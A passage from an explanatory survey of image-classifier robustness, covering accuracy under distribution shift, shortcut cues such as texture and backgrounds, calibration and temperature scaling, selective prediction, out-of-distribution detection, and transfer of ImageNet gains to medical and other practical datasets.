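The clearest exception is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. The task is to decide whether a small patch contains tumour tissue, and the shifted images come from a hospital whose slides were not used in training. Hospitals stain and scan slides differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the standard test, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%.

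This variation remained after averaging ten training runs of each model, so chance differences between runs do not fully explain it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not help either. Strong augmentation reduced the variation considerably but did not eliminate it. One possible cause is that many patches come from the same slide and closely resemble each other. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, replacing the test set with many altered copies of a few images also made accuracy under shift less predictable.

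### What a user can conclude from the line

When networks' accuracies on standard and shifted images fall close to a line, the network with the best standard accuracy will usually also be best on the shifted images, which makes choosing a classifier simple. The evidence for this is strong when choosing among ordinary ImageNet networks to classify new photographs of the same kind. Miller and colleagues also consider it reasonable to expect that if one shift follows a line, similar shifts will too.

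The loss of accuracy still matters even when it is predictable. On the rough ImageNet-V2 line above, EfficientNet-B7 would need about 91.5% accuracy on ImageNet to reach 84.3%, its present ImageNet score, on the new photographs. It would have to eliminate nearly half of its remaining errors on the standard test, and this estimate assumes that the line continues beyond the networks used to draw it.

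Fitting the line also requires correctly labelled images from the new setting and several networks to test on them. A user with one network and no such images can't tell whether a standard score of 95% would stay at 95% at the next hospital or fall to 50%.

Accuracy under distribution shift is not guaranteed to rise with accuracy on the standard test. For example, several networks might recognise tumours by the shape of the cells, and some might also use the colour of the stain, which is correlated with tumours in the training hospitals but not in a new one. The more a network relied on colour, the better it would do on the standard test and the worse it would do at the new hospital. Choosing the network with the highest standard score would then mean choosing the one that does worst at the new hospital.

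## Texture, background and other misleading cues, 2018 to today

A spurious feature is a cue that correlates with the label in the training images but not where the network is later used. The colour of a tissue stain is one example, and the background of a photograph can be another. Suppose that in a collection of bird photographs, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. A network that uses only the background labels 95% of the pictures correctly, while one that uses only the bird might get 84% right, because some species are hard to tell apart.

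A test set drawn at random from the same collection has the same proportions, so the background network scores 95% there too and appears better. It is wrong about every waterbird over land, but these pictures are too rare to lower the average much. To expose the shortcut, a tester has to find or make pictures in which the bird and the background do not match. Removing the shortcut can even lower the standard score. For a class of regression models, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and error on ordinary test data.

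Training also does little to push a network beyond a shortcut that works. Once the background alone gives 99% confidence in the correct label, the gradient for that label's score is only −0.01. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) found that when they trained a classifier on online comments, the training signal from comments that fitted the shortcut quickly vanished.

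### Cats with elephant skin

Texture is part of the object, so it is a less obvious shortcut than the background. But noise can destroy the texture of a cat's fur while leaving the cat's outline visible. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) follow texture or outline when the two conflict.

The experiment started with 160 pictures of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or many bottles side by side. The pictures covered 16 categories, and all four networks in the study classified every picture correctly. Style transfer then combined the contents of one picture with the texture of another, for example a cat's shape with an elephant's skin, to produce 1,280 cue-conflict images. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and chose one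 of the 16 categories. The instructions did not mention shape or texture.

The scores count only answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

| Network or people | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |

The three later networks are much more accurate than AlexNet on ImageNet, but they classified images by shape less often. They also differ from AlexNet in design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

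Classifiers can do well on ImageNet without relying much on shape. As evidence, Geirhos and colleagues cite BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 whose receptive fields Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge limited to small patches. A BagNet with 9×9-pixel patches cannot relate distant parts of an object to each other, but it still reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy. With 33×33-pixel patches it reached 86.4%, compared with 92.9% for the full ResNet-50.

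To make texture useless as a cue, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, creating Stylized-ImageNet. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture of a test image, a ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for one trained on ordinary ImageNet. Both networks had the same architecture, so the preference for texture came from the training images. The network trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a top-1 accuracy of only 60.2% on ordinary photographs, but training on both sets raised this to 74.6%. Further training on ImageNet alone brought it to 76.7%, slightly above the 76.1% of a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet.

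Training on both sets also lowered the mean corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3 and clearly improved performance on 13 of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. The network was 1.5 points less accurate on clean images than an ordinary ResNet-50, so higher clean accuracy cannot explain the gain.

It is less certain that greater use of shape explains the improved robustness. Repainting the training pictures also gives the network far more varied surfaces to learn from. The network trained only on repainted pictures was also more sensitive to blur than an ordinary one. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) cite later evidence that stylised training may improve robustness independently of shape.

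### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues also object to the cue-conflict images. The texture pictures contained colours and pieces of outline as well as texture. Style transfer also spread the texture over the background, which strengthened its signal in networks that add up evidence from the whole image. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons of the objects, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

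They therefore removed one cue at a time from 800 ordinary ImageNet photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6×6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people classified the same pictures, choosing from written category names instead of icons.

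The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals:

| Network or people | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 93% | 42% | 90% | 96% |

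ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy on images with reduced texture but only 28% after the finer shuffle. Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

These networks all have between 24 and 30 million parameters, so size does not explain the differences. Wightman and colleagues' modern training recipe more than doubled the share of accuracy that ResNet-50 kept after the finer shuffle. Some of that gain may come from augmentations that resemble the test, since cutting or masking parts of a training image also prepares a network for broken shapes.

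The cues a network relies on also depend on its training data. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 relied most on texture when trained on satellite images, and was especially sensitive to the loss of colour when trained on most of their medical datasets. A preference measured on ImageNet photographs may therefore not hold for a network trained on X-rays or satellite images.

### How much damage is the same amount of damage?

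A 6×6 shuffle and a smoothing filter may not destroy equal amounts of information. If the shuffle destroys more, it will reduce accuracy more than smoothing does, even in a network that depends equally on shape and texture. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to make the two kinds of damage comparable.

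They converted every picture into a list of hand-designed measurements and calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. A high J means that the categories are easy to separate. The damage done by an alteration is

SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(clean)

If J falls from 2 to 1.5, the semantic degradation index (SDI) is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues blurred pictures to remove texture and, separately, warped them to disrupt shape, using many strengths of each. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks they tested, including a ResNet-50, lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. This again suggests that the networks depend more on texture than on shape.

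The reversal arose partly because Jiang and colleagues changed the alterations as well as matching the damage. They used ordinary blur where the main test by Burgert and colleagues had used an edge-preserving filter, and warping instead of shuffling. At one fixed setting, before any matching, ResNet-50 already kept only 64% of its accuracy after blurring and 72% after warping. Blur also weakens outlines, so some of the loss may come from damaged shape.

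Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found another problem with the original images: networks often recognise neither cue. When convolutional networks could choose among all 1,000 ImageNet categories, their first answer matched the shape for 4% of the images and the texture for 21%. The usual score is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

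Kim and colleagues made 6,000 new images that show either a shape or a texture, and scored each answer by the rank of the correct category, with 1 for first place, ½ for second and so on. Texture accounted for 49% of ResNet-50's total score on these images, compared with 77% on the cue-conflict images. The result depends partly on the categories Kim and colleagues chose, ten of which people recognise by shape and ten by texture.

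The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Cue-conflict tests show which cue a network follows when texture and shape contradict each other, but a network that follows texture may also have detected the shape. Suppression tests show how much accuracy depends on one cue while the others remain, which is closer to what happens when a lens blurs or a sensor adds noise. Their results depend on how the cue is removed, and no method so far removes texture or shape cleanly. The evidence that training changes how much networks rely on each cue is stronger than the evidence that convolutional networks have a fixed bias.

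### Waterbirds and larger models

Backgrounds are easier to control than textures, because an experimenter can put any bird in front of any scene. The Waterbirds dataset shows birds on water or land backgrounds, and the background matches the kind of bird in most training pictures. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) used it to test whether larger models depend more on the background. They also trained models to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of portraits in which very few of the blond people are men.

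They divided each dataset into four groups, such as waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water, and recorded the highest error rate among them. The smallest group made up only about 1% of the training images in each dataset, so they gave every group equal total weight by dividing each image's loss by its group's share of the training set. An image from a group with 1% of the training set gets a weight of 100, and an image from a group with 70% gets about 1.4.

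On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues widened a ten-layer ResNet from 1 to 96 units of width. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Networks wide enough to fit every training image had worst-group errors above 60%, although their average error was lower.

In the Waterbirds experiment, Sagawa and colleagues kept the convolutional network fixed and varied the size of a simple classifier built on top of it. A pretrained ResNet-18 converted each picture into a list of features, and the classifier used between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of them. With 90 combinations, the worst-group error was 26.6%. Among models large enough to fit all the training pictures, the lowest worst-group error was 42.4%. Average error again fell as size increased.

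### Why a large model may prefer the shortcut

An overparameterised model has more than enough parameters to label every training image correctly, so it can memorise the images that its general rule gets wrong. Sagawa and colleagues propose that training favours the rule that leaves the fewest images to memorise.

In the collection of 1,000 birds, the background rule fails on 50 pictures and the bird rule on 160. If the bird rule is equally accurate in every group, the two compare as follows:

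| Rule | Pictures to memorise | Ordinary training error | Reweighted training error | Error on new birds with the "wrong" background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 50 | 5% | 50% | 100% |
| Bird | 160 | 16% | 16% | 16% |

A small model cannot memorise the 50 exceptions, the training pictures that the background rule mislabels. With reweighting, that rule gives a training error of 50%, so the small model learns to classify by the bird instead. A large model can reach zero training error with either rule by memorising the pictures the rule gets wrong. It learns the background rule because that requires less memorising, so it labels the 50 exceptions correctly in training but fails on new pictures like them.

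The training objective also matters, because without reweighting the background rule has the lower error in the table even for a small model. Sagawa and colleagues likewise found that ordinary training gave a high worst-group error at every size. Their result therefore shows that increasing size can undo the benefit of reweighting, but it doesn't show that small networks are generally safer.

They made the argument precise in a linear model, where training tends towards the solution with the smallest weights and each memorised example makes the weights larger. The squared size of the weights grows with the number of minority examples if the model uses the spurious feature, and with the total number of examples if it uses the real one. When the minority is small enough and the spurious feature clear enough, a sufficiently large model misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group.

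By the same reasoning, discarding most of the majority images should help. If half of the birds had the "wrong" background, a network using the background rule would have to memorise 500 pictures, while one using the bird rule would still have to memorise only 160. Sagawa and colleagues randomly removed images until all four groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of CelebA. A large network trained on these images had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The small network trained with reweighting on all the images had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%.

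With balanced groups, larger models did better on both measures in CelebA and Waterbirds. Size was harmful only when the training data was unbalanced and contained a clear shortcut. But balancing requires someone to know the shortcut in advance and label the training images by group.

### Larger ResNets and generative classifiers

Li and colleagues tested larger networks without reweighting as part of a comparison between ordinary and generative classifiers. An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of each label given the image. A generative classifier estimates the probability of the image given each label, p(image | label), multiplies it by how common the label is, and chooses the label with the highest product. To do this well, it has to model the whole image, including the bird as well as the background.

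The image classifier is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. To classify an image, it adds noise, predicts that noise once for each possible label, and chooses the label that gives the smallest error. The table compares its accuracy with that of ordinary ResNets. The harder test measures accuracy on the worst-performing group in Waterbirds and CelebA, on tissue images from a hospital not seen in training in Camelyon17, and on satellite images from the worst-performing region in later years in FMoW.

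| Dataset | ResNet, standard test | ResNet, harder test | Generative, standard test | Generative, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |

On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifier showed the same relationship between standard accuracy and accuracy on the harder test as the ResNets, so its higher standard accuracy accounts for its lead on the harder test. On CelebA it had effective robustness, since it did much better than the ResNets on the worst group even though its standard accuracy was slightly lower.

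The diffusion model had 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for ResNet-50, so Li and colleagues checked whether size could explain the difference. They trained ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 from scratch with 16 combinations of training settings. The larger networks did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon17. On FMoW, going from 50 to 101 layers helped, but going to 152 did not.

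ResNet-152 has only 60 million parameters, so this test alone does not rule out an effect of size at 395 million. The comparison on online comments is better controlled, because both kinds of classifier had the same architecture and number of parameters. The generative classifier correctly classified 61.4% of the worst group, compared with 35.7% for the ordinary one, but its average accuracy was lower (79.8% compared with 91.4%).

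Enlarging the generative classifier did not always help either. It improved accuracy on FMoW, but a model 5.5 times smaller did better on images from the unfamiliar hospital in Camelyon17. Generative classifiers are also slow. For each Waterbirds picture, the diffusion model tests 100 noise samples with each of the two labels, which takes 200 passes through the network.

Li and colleagues trained these models from scratch to keep the comparison fair. In a separate test on CelebA, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet did better than one trained from scratch, but it did not close most of the gap to the generative classifier. They did not test larger pretrained networks, so they could not tell whether size helps more after pretraining.

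### Equal scores, different cues

When several rules fit the training images and do equally well on the standard test, the data do not determine which one a network learns, a problem called underspecification. Small choices in training can then determine the rule without affecting the standard score. The tissue classifiers in the previous section fit this description, since they scored very differently at a new hospital despite equal standard scores.

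Repeating the training and comparing standard scores does not reveal whether classifiers rely on misleading cues. A hundred networks that all learned to recognise waterbirds by the water would have almost identical scores. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) trained each model 100 times, changing only the seed, which determines the random choices in training. Larger image classifiers produced fewer outliers, but their scores were no less spread out. Coakley and Gundersen call a model robust if its scores vary little between runs, which is a different property from robustness to distribution shift.

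## Confidence on shifted and unfamiliar images, 2017 to today

A classifier that relies on a misleading cue will make mistakes, and its confidence can determine whether anyone catches them. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car whose network detects obstacles. If the network's confidence is low, the car can rely more on its other sensors when deciding whether to brake. A hospital can likewise pass a low-confidence automated diagnosis to a doctor.

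Such a fallback needs a threshold. Suppose a hospital sends every image classified with less than 80% confidence to a doctor. The doctor can then correct a wrong answer with 55% confidence, but won't see one with 97% confidence. Raising the threshold to 98% would catch this mistake, but the doctor would also have to review the many correct answers with 97% confidence.

### Expected calibration error

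The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts a network's answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. If bin m contains n_m of the n images,

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here is an example with 100 images and three bins:

| Confidence range | Images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Gap × share of images |
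|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 20 | 50% | 60% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 60% to 85% | 30 | 75% | 60% | 15 | 4.5 |
| Above 85% | 50 | 95% | 90% | 5 | 2.5 |

The ECE is 9%, while average confidence over all 100 images is 80% and accuracy is 75%, a difference of 5 points. The ECE is larger because the network is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the others, and these gaps partly cancel in the overall averages but not in the ECE.

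A low ECE does not make a classifier useful. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting how common each class is. On ImageNet, a program that labels every picture "strawberry" with 0.1% confidence has an ECE of zero.

The number of bins also affects ECE. When a bin has few images, its accuracy and confidence differ by chance, and ECE counts every difference as an error. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) that ECE could rise or fall with accuracy in the same group of ResNets, depending on the number of bins. They used 100 bins with equal numbers of images, whereas Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, so ECE values from the two papers are not directly comparable.

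### Why larger networks became overconfident

Guo and colleagues reported that modern networks were worse calibrated than those of a decade earlier. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the five-layer LeNet had an ECE of 4.9%. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5%, and its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

They then varied the size of ResNets on CIFAR-100. In one experiment they kept 64 filters per layer and added layers, and in another they kept 14 layers and added filters. ECE rose substantially with both depth and width, even where the larger networks made fewer errors.

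The training loss may explain this overconfidence. A large network eventually labels almost every training image correctly, but it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. Raising the confidence in a correct label from 90% to 99% reduces the loss on that image from 0.105 to 0.010. The added confidence is justified on the training images but not on new ones. Late in one ResNet's training, its error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its confidence overfitted to the training images.

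Larger size, batch normalisation and weaker weight decay were all associated with worse calibration, but Guo and colleagues do not claim to have proved what causes it. The difference between old and new networks was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where LeNet had an ECE of 3.0% and the 110-layer ResNet 4.6%.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that a single number could correct most of the overconfidence. The method, temperature scaling, has three steps:

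1. Train the network as usual, then fix its weights.
2. Run it on labelled images that it did not train on, divide all its scores by a number T, the temperature, and apply softmax. Choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss.
3. Divide the scores by this T for every new image.

In the earlier softmax example, T = 2 turns the scores 2, 1 and 0 into 1, 0.5 and 0, which changes the confidences from 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% to 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%. Temperature scaling keeps the scores in the same order, so it never changes the network's answer or accuracy.

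| Network | Images | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | CIFAR-100 | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| DenseNet-40 | CIFAR-100 | 10.4% | 1.2% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | ImageNet | 6.3% | 2.0% |

After the scores were rescaled, the 110-layer ResNet was better calibrated than LeNet. A more flexible correction multiplied the 100 scores by a 100×100 matrix of learned weights. It overfitted the images used to fit it, which raised the ResNet's expected calibration error (ECE) to 25.5%.

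Guo and colleagues assumed that the images used to choose T and the images the network would later classify came from the same distribution.

### Calibration as corruption increases

Ovadia and colleagues tested what happens when that assumption fails. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet and measured their calibration on 80 corrupted versions of the test images, covering 16 types of corruption at five severities. Accuracy and calibration both deteriorated as the corruption became more severe, whichever method they used to improve the confidences. The table shows how ECE varied across the 80 versions:

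| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout during testing | 1.7% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling still helped, but much less than on clean images, because accuracy usually falls faster than confidence. Suppose a temperature T brings a network's average confidence on clean images down to 76%, equal to its accuracy. Heavy blur then reduces accuracy to 40% but average confidence only to 55%. Closing this gap requires a larger T, which nobody can choose without labelled blurred images. Minderer and colleagues found that the best temperature rose with the severity of corruption for most networks.

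Temperature scaling can even make calibration worse. When Ovadia and colleagues altered the data given to a network that predicts ad clicks, the median expected calibration error (ECE) was 11.3% with temperature scaling and 9.7% without it.

An ensemble averages the confidences of several networks trained from different random weights. If five networks each give 90% confidence to a different label, the average for any one label is at most 26%. Disagreement on a damaged image therefore lowers the ensemble's confidence. Five networks gave most of the benefit but needed five times the computation of one.

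An ensemble has more parameters than a single network, so Ovadia and colleagues checked whether the extra parameters explained its advantage. On CIFAR-10 they doubled the number of filters in a 20-layer ResNet. Under medium and strong corruption, the wider network was neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the original.

The dropout method keeps dropout on during testing and averages 128 predictions. Its ECE is lower than the uncorrected network's, but its Brier score is worse (median 0.754 against 0.733, where lower is better). The Brier score is based on the squared differences between the confidences and the correct label, so it also penalises uninformative predictions, even when they are well calibrated.

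### Newer families and the effect of size

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues repeated Guo and colleagues' 2017 comparison with 180 models. Several recent families were more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet and the ResNets and DenseNets of the 2017 study, so higher accuracy no longer went with worse calibration across families. These recent families included BiT, which consists of ResNets trained on large image collections, and two kinds of network without convolutions.

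Within most families, however, larger networks were still slightly worse calibrated on ordinary ImageNet images after temperature scaling. A BiT network with 26 million parameters had an ECE of 1.9%, and one with 388 million had 2.4%. More training data did not explain the differences between families. The smaller network's ECE stayed at 1.9% when its training set grew from 1.3 million to 300 million images.

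Under corruption, the effect of size reversed. In most families, the larger networks' calibration deteriorated more slowly, so they were better calibrated than the smaller ones at high severities. This seems to contradict Ovadia and colleagues' experiment with wider networks, but their 20-layer network with twice as many filters was much smaller than the larger BiT models and was trained only on CIFAR-10.

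Much of the larger networks' advantage in calibration went along with their higher accuracy. For the ResNeXts trained on Instagram pictures, a simple curve predicted ECE from the error rate across different sizes and test sets, so a larger network was about as well calibrated on shifted images as its error rate suggested. Some link between accuracy and calibration is unavoidable, since random noise in a network's predictions worsens both.

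### EfficientNet and label smoothing

Unlike every other family in the study, the EfficientNets (B1 to B7, trained with Noisy Student) were underconfident on clean images. Their ECE could fall as corruption became more severe, because corruption lowered their accuracy towards their confidence. After temperature scaling, their calibration worsened under corruption, as it did for the other networks.

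Minderer and colleagues suspect label smoothing, which they used in no other model family. With a smoothing of 0.1 and 1,000 categories, the training target for the correct label is about 90%. A network that matches this target exactly is about 90% confident even if it is always right.

They tested this by training several EfficientNet-B4 networks with different amounts of label smoothing. Before temperature scaling, networks with some smoothing had the lowest ECE, and the best amount depended on the severity of the corruption. After temperature scaling, the network without smoothing was best at every severity. So label smoothing had only lowered the confidences, which temperature scaling can do more precisely. A low ECE for an EfficientNet on corrupted images may be due more to its training recipe than to its size or design.

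### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, the classifier classifies an image only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, and the rest go to a person or another system. Coverage is the share of images it classifies, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those images.

The best confidence threshold depends on how bad a mistake is compared with asking a doctor. If a mistake is ten times as bad, the classifier should answer only when it has less than a 10% chance of being wrong, or more than 90% confidence. If its answers with 90% confidence are right only 80% of the time, giving one is on average twice as bad as asking the doctor.

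Minderer and colleagues compared a large BiT network with a small one in this setting. The large network's error rate was 8 points lower, but its ECE was 0.9 points higher. Its total cost was lower as long as the classifier declined no more than 70% of the images. Other pairs of networks gave similar results, so in this scenario a small improvement in calibration was not worth a large loss of accuracy.

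Selective prediction requires a classifier to give its wrong answers less confidence than its right ones, which calibration does not guarantee. A network that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate its mistakes from its correct answers.

*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil et al., 2023) compared 523 ImageNet classifiers. Some vision transformers, which do not use convolutions, performed best. One was 99% accurate on the 47% of images it was most confident about, and 95% accurate on the top 80%. EfficientNetV2-XL could not reach 95% accuracy at any confidence threshold, because some of its mistakes were among its most confident answers. A large, modern convolutional network can therefore be a poor choice for selective prediction, though this one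 result does not show how EfficientNets rank as a family.

### Detecting images of unknown classes

The simplest way to detect images of unknown classes is to reject any image whose highest softmax confidence is below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) described the method as still hard to outperform.

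A common measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a random image from a known class gets higher confidence than a random one from an unknown class. Suppose three known images get confidences of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two unknown ones get 70% and 50%. The known image has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

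The method can work even when the confidences are misleading. When Hendrycks and Gimpel showed pictures of random noise to a simple network trained on handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. The AUROC was still 90%, because the network was even more confident on most real digits. A Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 72% on photographs of landscapes and rooms, and the AUROC was 95%.

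A classifier with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms if unknown images are rare. Suppose a threshold rejects 90% of unknown images and 10% of known ones, and one image in 100 is unknown. Out of 10,000 images, the classifier rejects 90 unknown ones and 990 known ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported measures that account for how common each kind of image is.

### Whether better classifiers reject unknown classes better

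Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that networks that classified known categories more accurately also tended to be better at detecting objects from new ones. Across several small datasets and three training methods, accuracy on known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with AUROC, which measured how well the networks separated known classes from new ones.

They then tested ImageNet networks, including VGGs, ResNets and EfficientNets, on images from 1,000 other categories. An easy version used categories unlike those in the training set, and a hard version used similar ones. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.63 on the easy version and 0.88 on the hard one. No family, including EfficientNet, was much better than the others. Among ResNets alone, the correlations were 1.00 and 0.99, so the more accurate ResNets were also better at rejecting unknown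 classes.

Vaze and colleagues explain the link between accuracy and the detection of unfamiliar classes through calibration. Cross-entropy loss favors confidences that match the probability of being correct, so a network with a lower error on new images should also have confidences that better reflect its uncertainty. This explanation is less convincing than their measurements, because Guo and colleagues had found that calibration can worsen as accuracy improves, and good calibration on known classes does not guarantee good calibration on images from other classes.

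Vaze and colleagues also improved the training of a small VGG-like network with stronger augmentation, longer training and label smoothing. They replaced the highest softmax confidence with the highest raw score. Scores of 10 and 9 give the same softmax confidences (73% and 27%) as scores of 2 and 1, but the lower scores may indicate that the image resembles neither class. With these changes, the simple method beat the best published results on four of six standard tests, including some results from much more complicated methods.

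Other evidence favours combining networks. *What classifiers know what they don't?* (Belghazi and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared eight methods at ImageNet scale, on both known and unknown classes. Ensembles of ordinary classifiers did best, along with MIMO, which trains several classifiers inside a single network.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A user with unlabelled images from a new setting might be able to estimate a network's accuracy on them from its confidences. One method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), sets a confidence threshold using labelled images from the original distribution. If the network is 80% accurate on those images, ATC chooses the threshold that its confidence exceeds on 80% of them. If its confidence exceeds that threshold on only 55% of the new images, ATC estimates 55% accuracy. Another method, agreement, compares how often different networks give the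 same answer.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it calculated the rank correlation between the estimated and true accuracies, which is 1 if a method ranks the models perfectly and about 0 if the ranking is random. The last column gives the number of methods with a correlation above 0.7.

| Shifted images | ATC | Agreement | Methods above 0.7 |
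|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, highest severity | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4 of 10 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 of 10 |
| ObjectNet | 0.79 | 0.97 | 5 of 10 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1 of 10 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 of 10 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 of 10 |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 of 10 |

The best label-free methods ranked networks almost perfectly on ImageNet-V2, but ranking the networks by standard ImageNet accuracy would have given nearly the same order. On the Camelyon17 tissue images, where standard accuracy is a poor guide, most of the label-free methods failed too. Even when a method ranks networks well, its accuracy estimates may not be close to the true values.

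Yu and colleagues attribute the failures on Waterbirds and CelebA to confident mistakes. A network that associates blond hair with women may confidently classify a blond man as not blond, and a method based on confidence then counts the answer as probably correct. Networks that share a shortcut can also agree on a wrong answer. No method can work for every shift, because a change in the labels alone lowers accuracy without affecting the pictures or the network's confidences.

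Yu and colleagues also compared two architectures on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven categories. Most methods, with the exception of ATC, ranked models that used ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, less well than models that used the smaller ResNet-50. They conclude that the accuracy of larger models is generally harder to predict, but the two architectures differ in type as well as size, and the comparison covers only one dataset.

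## Tests in medicine, wildlife monitoring, driving, deepfake detection and across countries

A user with labelled images from a new setting can use them to fine-tune a network (train it further) as well as to estimate its accuracy there. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned 19 networks on images from medicine, farming, wildlife monitoring and other fields to test whether the networks with the highest ImageNet accuracy also did best on these tasks.

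### ImageNet networks on six practical tasks

The networks ranged from AlexNet, with 56.5% accuracy on ImageNet, to recent ones with up to 83.4%. They included VGGs, ResNets, EfficientNets and three vision transformers, and Fang and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each network. They used only datasets of images collected for classification, whereas most benchmarks reuse pictures that people posted on the web for other reasons. Four of the six datasets came from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the best model for a sponsor's data.

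The table gives the slope of a line fitted to the networks with more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 100, so a slope of 0.11 means that a one-point gain on ImageNet goes with a gain of 0.11 points on the new task.

| Dataset | Task | Training images | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | Identify proteins in microscope images | 22,582 | 0.29 |
| Caltech Camera Traps | Name the animal | 14,071 | 0.11 |
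| SIIM-ISIC | Detect melanoma in photographs of skin | 46,372 | 0.05 |
| Cassava | Identify leaf diseases | 17,118 | 0.02 |
| APTOS | Grade diabetic eye disease | 2,930 | 0.01 |
| EuroSAT | Classify land use in satellite images | 21,600 | 0.00 |

From AlexNet upwards, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better, but the trend largely disappeared above 70% ImageNet accuracy. By these slopes, a ten-point gain on ImageNet corresponds to a gain of 2.9 points on the protein images, 1.1 on the camera traps and at most half a point on the other four tasks. On those four, architectures newer than VGG brought little or no improvement.

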